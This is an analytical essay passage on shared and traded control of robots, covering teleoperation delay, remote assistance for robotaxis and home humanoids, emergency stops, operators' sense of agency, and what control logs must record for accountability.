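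A haptic handle adds another source of instability. Delayed resistance from the robot's outward movement may reach the operator's hand when the hand is already moving back, and push it further back.

Operators therefore tend to move a little, wait to see the result, and move again. This keeps the arm stable but wastes time. Ten corrections of 1 second each take 10 seconds without delay and 50 seconds if the operator waits 4 seconds after each one.

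Exchanged control avoids most of these waits if the robot can complete a step using its own sensors. In the example with 9 minutes of neglect time, a 4-second delay in one decision lengthens the 10-minute cycle by less than 1%. The robot must still be able to stop by itself when help would come too late.

Simultaneous control can also tolerate some delay if the robot does its share of the work locally. In *A Pilot Study in Vision-Based Augmented Telemanipulation for Remote Assembly*, Bohren, Papazov and colleagues described a system that adjusts the operator's motion commands using a three-dimensional model of the scene at the remote site. Bohren, Paxton and colleagues continued the work in *Semi-Autonomous Telerobotic Assembly over High-Latency Networks* (2016).

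*A preliminary study of an intent-recognition-based traded control architecture* tested exchanged control over a connection with a 4-second round trip. Fifteen people spent two hours each assembling and dismantling a lattice with a simulated arm. Software inferred the operator's intent from a model of the scene and the task, then automatically passed control to an autonomous system at the remote end. Operators performed better with this help than without it. This result supports local autonomy but does not show that taking turns is better than blending human and autonomous control under the same delay.

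In *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (2016), Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues describe a humanoid robot for the trials of a disaster-response competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators specified the manipulation task, and software on the robot and at a remote workstation divided the rest of the work. They report that the system performed reliably in their tests despite a slow and unreliable connection.

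### Remote help for driverless taxis and trucks

Driverless vehicles are now the largest public test of how many robots one person can oversee. The world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in Salvador (2026), *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*.

In February 2026, the US company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, 2026). Not all of the vehicles are on the road at once, however. Together they cover about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If they average 15 miles an hour in service, about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or about 23 per agent.

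Human Progress (2026) reports that China's regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, the world's 8,000 robotaxis would need about 2,700 people on duty, compared with about 190 at Waymo's ratio.

Waymo's agents wait in a shared pool rather than each watching a set of vehicles, and software assigns each request to any free agent with the right certification. Pooling shortens queues because a request waits only when every suitable agent is busy. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

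Seven companies answered safety questions from US senator Edward Markey with letters describing what their remote staff may do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can only give information or advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) added delay figures from later correspondence.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Delay in one direction (milliseconds) |
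|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
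| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Most of these arrangements are exchanged control at the level of decisions, since the vehicle does all the steering and braking. Tesla's staff, however, can take over a vehicle that is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour and drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but had used it only in training.

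The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h and about 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit. No one has established a comparable threshold for advice. A late suggestion does less harm if the vehicle checks it against what its sensors detect now, and all seven companies say their vehicles do this.

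The vehicle's check on the agent can fail. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The office asks whether the agent had seen outdated images or lacked a US driving licence, but does not know the answer. Whatever the cause, an agent has little time to understand the scene in an exchange that lasts seconds.

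The companies also plan for overloaded remote staff. Zoox monitors their workload and can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis. If nobody responds to an Aurora truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. This makes waiting safer but delays the delivery. The fan-out estimate also assumes that robots need help independently of one another, but a closed bridge could prompt dozens of requests at once.

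May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot work out the vehicles' neglect time. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests that its vehicles got better at handling such obstacles, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of requests fell.

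Remote staff can also have duties beyond guiding vehicles. The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* describes people who monitor driverless trucks, talk to police and emergency crews, switch on hazard lights and help shut a truck down at an officer's request. A fleet needs enough staff for these duties even if its trucks rarely need driving advice.

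### A remote operator inside the home

NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X, uses the same kind of help. 1X says on its website that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for chores it doesn't know (quoted in The NESS, 2025). But when 1X launched NEO in October 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported that every chore still needed a remote operator watching through the robot's cameras. According to OODA Loop, 1X planned to deliver NEO by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without human help.

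Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes remote operators who wear virtual-reality headsets and control the robot directly at times the owner has chosen. The robot and the operator may take turns over a whole day, but NT is close to 0 during the session. An hour of folding laundry therefore takes at least an hour of an operator's time, and one operator can serve only one home at once. If NEO could fold for 9 minutes and then need 1 minute of help, the same hour would take about 6 minutes of the operator's time.

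It would also cut the time a stranger spends looking into the home from an hour to 6 minutes. Longer neglect time therefore protects privacy as well as saving labour, provided that the cameras transmit only while the operator is helping. Streaming video all day so that someone can spot trouble would remove the privacy benefit.

A household robot's operator has to see inside the home to do the job, but robotaxi companies can more easily limit what remote staff see, because most of the difficult decisions concern the road. Motional gives its agents access to the exterior cameras but not to cameras or microphones in the cabin. Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably requires a view of the interior.

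1X lets owners keep NEO out of chosen parts of the home, and it may be able to blur people in its operators' view. Closing off a bedroom keeps it private, but the robot then cannot collect laundry there. Blurring hides a face but not a letter or a box of medicine on the table, and it could make it harder for the operator to see exactly where a child's hand is. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale, with the robot working better the more data its owner shares. The owner's choice about how much to share also applies to guests and children.

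The Robot Report suggests that 1X should embrace remote operation and offer NEO as a way for people to do housework from miles away. It warns that cameras and microphones remain a risk even with vetted operators and encrypted data, and that the company would have to make clear when a person is in control. Otherwise, people in the room could not tell whether the robot was working alone or a stranger was watching them through it.

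## Who has the final say and who is answerable

Suppose a home robot knocks a kettle off the stove and scalds someone. The remote operator was steering the robot away from the kettle, the software was steering it towards the kettle, and the owner was shouting from the doorway with no way to switch it off. Whose command prevailed, who could have stopped the robot and who should be held responsible for the injury are separate questions that may have different answers.

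In an experiment with a robot that feeds people, the participants had a say over the meal, but the researchers would presumably have had to answer for an injury. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, let ten people with mobility impairments choose what to eat and, in some modes, how and when the robot delivered each bite. Another person sat close to the robot and could stop it. Two participants had little or no neck movement, so they could hardly have pulled away from the fork.

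### Whose command prevails

When the operator and the robot push in exactly opposite directions, an arm that blends their commands goes the operator's way only if

(1 − a) · |u_human| > a · |u_robot|,

where a is the robot's weight. With a = 0.25, the operator prevails with any command more than a third as strong as the robot's. With a = 0.75, it has to be more than three times as strong. If the joystick and the robot have the same top speed, an operator can't overrule a robot at full speed once a reaches 0.5. Abbink and colleagues accept that this kind of mixing may work well where the automation is always reliable, but they expect problems when a driver wants to overrule it. On a haptic wheel, the driver can at least push harder.

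An operator who can stop a robot can't always steer it. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a robot arm whose software blends the operator's chosen direction with the robot's, while the joystick alone sets the speed. When the robot's weight in the blend is 1, the arm moves towards the robot's goal whether the operator pushes the stick forward or pulls it back. Letting go stops the arm, but to choose a different direction the operator has to turn down the dial that sets the weight.

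In exchanged control, who has the final say depends on who may switch control. The operators of Chiou's mobile robot could always take control back from the software, but the software could also take it back from them, so neither had the final say. A designer can give the operator the final say by barring the software from taking control until the operator returns it, but then the software cannot step in if the operator faints.

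### Disagreements that nobody notices

Blending can resolve a disagreement between the operator's and the robot's commands, but it can also hide it. Suppose the operator commands the arm forward at 10 cm per second, the robot commands it backward at the same speed, and the robot's command has a weight of 0.25 in the blend. The arm moves forward at 5 cm per second. The operator may think the arm is a bit sluggish and not realize that the robot is commanding the opposite direction. On the arm that Collier and colleagues built, the sluggishness would disappear too, because the stick sets the speed. If the robot's weight then rose above 0.5, the arm would reverse without any earlier sign of trouble.

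Collier and colleagues tested how well people notice a robot's share of control. Their 24 participants grasped a small can in five pairs of attempts, without knowing the assistance weights, and judged which attempt in each pair had more assistance. When the weights differed by 0.1, most people judged the assistance equal. When they differed by 0.2 or more, most answered correctly. On average, participants got three of the five pairs right. The robot was heading for the can the person wanted, so the test shows how well people notice help. They might notice the robot's share more readily if it went for the wrong can.

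Collier and colleagues propose monitoring the angle between the operator's command and the arm's motion. The angle tended to be larger when people felt less in control. This measure would help detect a robot that pulls sideways, but it misses the case above, in which the arm moves exactly where the operator points while the robot's command points the opposite way. A display that also showed the robot's command would reveal the conflict before the weight changed.

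### Who can stop the robot

An emergency stop has to act on the combined command, after the blending:

u = s · [(1 − a) · u_human + a · u_robot],

where s is normally 1 and becomes 0 when someone presses the button. A button that cancelled only the operator's command would leave the robot's share running. One that cancelled only the robot's would let a startled operator keep pushing the arm into whatever it had hit.

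Cancelling a robot's action may not stop the robot. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes a simulated kitchen in which people choose between two robot actions by imagining a left or right movement, which scalp electrodes detect. If the software misreads the choice, the user can clench their jaw before the robot acts, and the robot then carries out the other action. This corrects a wrong choice between "pick" and "place", but it doesn't help a user who wants neither, or one who notices a problem after the arm has started to move.

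A user also has to be able to reach the control that stops a robot. In a survey about household robots in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) told respondents that only an on-off switch could turn the robots off, and that for tasks away from home they should assume they had left the robot on. A user in another city could therefore drive one of the robots but couldn't switch it off. The three others worked alone or had a different operator. A remote user could stop one of these by taking it over, but the survey's descriptions gave no sure way to stop the other two.

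Two of the feeding robot's safeguards didn't depend on anyone's reactions. Its software kept the arm out of a zone around the user's face, and the arm stopped as soon as it touched anything on the way there. But stopping is not always safe. Although a fork that stops 10 cm from someone's face is harmless, one that stops inside the mouth of a person who cannot turn their head may need to withdraw. With such a robot, the person holding the button should also have a "back away" command.

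### What standards and law presuppose

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers stop functions and a "single point of control", which means that while one device controls the robot, no other source may start it moving. A stop function can work under either simultaneous or exchanged control, because it can interrupt blended motion as easily as a robot's turn. Single point of control fits exchanged control most naturally. An arm under simultaneous control might still comply if only the joystick can set it in motion, as on Collier's arm. The principle is harder to reconcile with an arm that blends both inputs and starts towards its own goal while the joystick is centred.

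Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include only some robots. Once its duties apply, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override and stop it. Simultaneous or exchanged control could meet this requirement, but both could also fail it, since a person may have a takeover button and no time to use it. EU Regulation 2023/1230, on machinery, provides for a supervisory function in autonomous mobile machines. This presupposes exchanged control, because the machine works by itself unless the supervisor, who watches from a distance, steps in.

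Lawmakers had little evidence about what keeps people in charge. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched five databases and found 22 empirical studies of whether people keep their autonomy and sense of agency around robots. They write that the AI Act requires developers to attend to both but offers limited guidance on how to do so. They excluded robots that need a human operator, so their review cannot be used to compare sharing control with taking turns. They also found hardly any research on long-term effects in real settings.

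### How much control people feel they have

The sense of agency is a person's feeling of controlling their actions and the consequences. This feeling isn't the same as control, as shown by the students who thought Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm was following them. But someone who feels that a robot acted on its own may be less willing to answer for the result, and may stop using the robot.

In the same grasping test, Collier and colleagues asked people to rate four statements, such as that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Ratings fell as the robot's control weight rose from 0 to 1, most clearly in the middle of the range. The arm also took shorter paths when the robot had more weight, so people tended to feel most in control when performance was worst (the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52). In some cases, though, the path was close to the shortest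 possible and the person's rating stayed above neutral. These results come from one easy task in which the software already knew the goal.

Participants then set the weight themselves with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee, eight times each. The average weight was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials and near 1 in about a fifth. In under 5%, people turned the robot's help off completely. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials nobody moved it after the trial began, so these averages do not necessarily show a preference for equal shares. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention. If so, a dial gives operators little authority, because in practice the designer's starting value determines how much control they have.

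The brain-controlled kitchen experiment appears to show the opposite. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, each with a robot, to serve themselves a meal and a drink. At the most manual level, they steered their robot by looking at parts of the screen and chose each action by imagining a movement. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. At the most automated level, they chose only the food and the drink. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports that participants rated the most manual level significantly worse than the others for sense of agency, as well as for performance and ease of use.

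The input device probably explains much of the difference, because giving more commands makes people feel more in control only if the commands work. A joystick reliably registers what the hand does, so on Collier's arm the robot was the main source of any mismatch between a command and its result. Software that reads brain signals often gets the command wrong before the robot receives it. At the manual level, users also had to repeat both the eye selection and the imagined movement after every failed grasp.

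PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* reports that the middle level of automation had a success rate of 80%, against 66.7% for full automation, and preserved a stronger sense of agency. If each of the 15 pairs counted once, that is 12 successes against 10. The study makes a weaker claim about agency, describing it as similarly preserved at both levels. Full automation also relied on brain signals alone, without the jaw clench, so a misread choice of drink could go uncorrected and fail the task.

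### How much control people want

People who need a robot's help don't all want the same amount of control over it. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared four modes for controlling a feeding robot. In one, the user chose how the fork picked up the food, at what angle it reached the mouth, and when it approached. Each of the other three modes automated one of those choices. Participants tried each automated mode twice, once with a deliberate error from which the robot then recovered.

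Their ratings did not differ significantly between the modes. They said that making all the choices took more effort than the fully automatic feeding they had tried earlier, but that automating just one choice did not really reduce the effort. One man disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single order. Another wanted the robot to operate automatically and ask him how to proceed if something went wrong. On average they would accept errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. Eight more people with impairments watched the modes on video, and their ratings did not differ significantly either.

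Ten participants are too few to show that people with impairments are indifferent to autonomy. The robot also planned and performed every movement in every mode, so the study compared different amounts of exchanged control and did not test simultaneous control. Full teleoperation was not a realistic alternative for this task. One participant, who had used a robot arm without any automation, said that getting a single piece of fruit to his mouth that way would take about 45 minutes, while the trials averaged a minute and a half.

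Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied with operating a robotic arm manually than with full autonomy, even though autonomy took significantly less effort.

Yang and colleagues asked who else is involved. Their 21 respondents, all aged 18 to 34 and most of them women, rated four versions of a household robot on a five-point scale of agency. From the answers the researchers built a statistical model, which gives these scores:

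| Who directs the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user, by remote control | 3.4 |
| The robot, after the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| The robot, with the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired remote operator | 1.4 |

A robot with a human at the controls scored about as low as one with nobody at the controls, because the human was a stranger. For users who trusted the hired operator, the predicted score rose to 2.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. That may be right, but the description of the user-taught robot also said that users could take over with a controller if they didn't like what it did. The higher score may be due as much to that option as to the teaching.

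Respondents' preferences depended on the risk of the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. They had only read about the robots and seen them in a short video. Some people doubted that they could drive the robot well, and a person recovering from surgery might do it worse than the software would, so those who want control in a dangerous task are not necessarily the safest people to have it.

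### What a log of blended control must contain

An investigator needs a record to establish who caused an accident, because feelings and preferences can't establish that. In simultaneous control, a record of the robot's motion is not enough.

In the earlier blending example, the operator pushed straight ahead at (0.10, 0.00) metres per second, the robot commanded (0.06, 0.08) with a weight of 0.25, and the gripper moved at (0.09, 0.02). If the two commands were swapped and the robot's weight were 0.75, the gripper would move the same way, but the sideways motion would come from the operator's command instead of the robot's.

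Adding the operator's command to the log is not enough. The log would then show that the robot shifted the motion by (−0.01, 0.02), but this could result from a weight of 0.25 on the robot command above or a weight of 0.5 on the milder command (0.08, 0.04). The first robot command differs more from the operator's but has less influence on the motion, while the second is closer to the operator's and has equal weight. The log therefore has to contain both commands and the weight, all timestamped by the same clock. If the controller uses separate weights for different directions, the log has to include all of them.

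With that information, an investigator can recalculate the motion with the robot's weight at 0 and then at 1. If the arm hits the jar only when the robot's command is included, the collision depended on that command. In the earlier example of the post, either command alone would have avoided the collision, so the fault lies in the rule that averaged them, and the investigator should question whoever designed or approved that rule. An investigator who checked only the two commands would miss this fault.

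The recalculation is only approximate, because operators would have pushed differently if the arm had moved differently. The record takes up only about 14 megabytes an hour if it stores six numbers for each command, six weights and a time stamp 50 times a second, at 4 bytes each.

To explain why a robot with a learned policy issued its command, the investigator would also want the camera images it was responding to, but a household may not want anyone to keep images from inside the home. If the policy learned from operators' corrections, part of the explanation may be that an operator corrected it badly months earlier.

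### Why "who had control" can be the wrong question

Exchanged control needs a much simpler record than simultaneous control. A list of handovers with times and names shows whose command moved the robot at any moment. The list needs names because in the brain-controlled kitchen, one user could borrow another's robot to fetch a drink. This simpler record is the main reason to think that taking turns makes accountability clearer, which is true as far as the cause of the motion is concerned.

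Using the list to assign blame can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the earlier handover example, the arm warned its operator 2 seconds before it would reach a box, but the operator needed 4 seconds to respond. If the arm passes control with the warning and doesn't brake, the list accurately shows the operator in control for those 2 seconds and at the moment of impact. The blame would then fall on the only party that had no chance to prevent the collision.

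Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the people who built it. Evidence on late takeovers shows how easily this could happen, since drivers may not steer steadily until well after they take hold of the wheel.

The list can also put too much blame on the machine. In the case of the Waymo vehicle and the school bus, a record of who controlled the wheel would leave out the remote agent who gave the incorrect information and whoever decided how much time and training the agent had.

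A defender of exchanged control can reply that the only problem is that the log records too little. It could also record when the robot detected the problem, when it gave the warning and when the operator confirmed that they were ready. For assigning responsibility, the robot's turn could then last until the operator has had, for instance, 4 seconds and has confirmed. Under that rule the collision with the box falls in the robot's turn, and the maker has to explain it. I find this persuasive for a single operator with a single robot, because the extra entries are easy to collect and nobody has to separate two commands.

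The reply is weaker when the operator nominally had enough time. An operator supervising ten robots may get a 10-second warning from one while steering another out of a doorway. The log would show a fair handover and an operator who failed to respond. To see what went wrong, an investigator would need to know what else was on the operator's screen and who decided that one person could manage ten robots.

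Simultaneous control doesn't protect anyone from becoming a crumple zone either. It may even make the operator easier to blame. The record contains a human command at every instant, even when that command's weight was 0.1, so a lawyer could truthfully say that the operator's hand was on the stick throughout.

Blended and exchanged control ultimately differ in the evidence they leave about the party that did not prevail. A blended system has both commands available whenever it moves. In exchanged control, the robot's planner can keep running during the operator's turn, as it does behind the headset that Jiang and colleagues designed, so the log can show whether the robot would have missed the box. During the robot's turn, however, the log has no equivalent record of what a supervisor would have done, even if they were watching and would have steered left.
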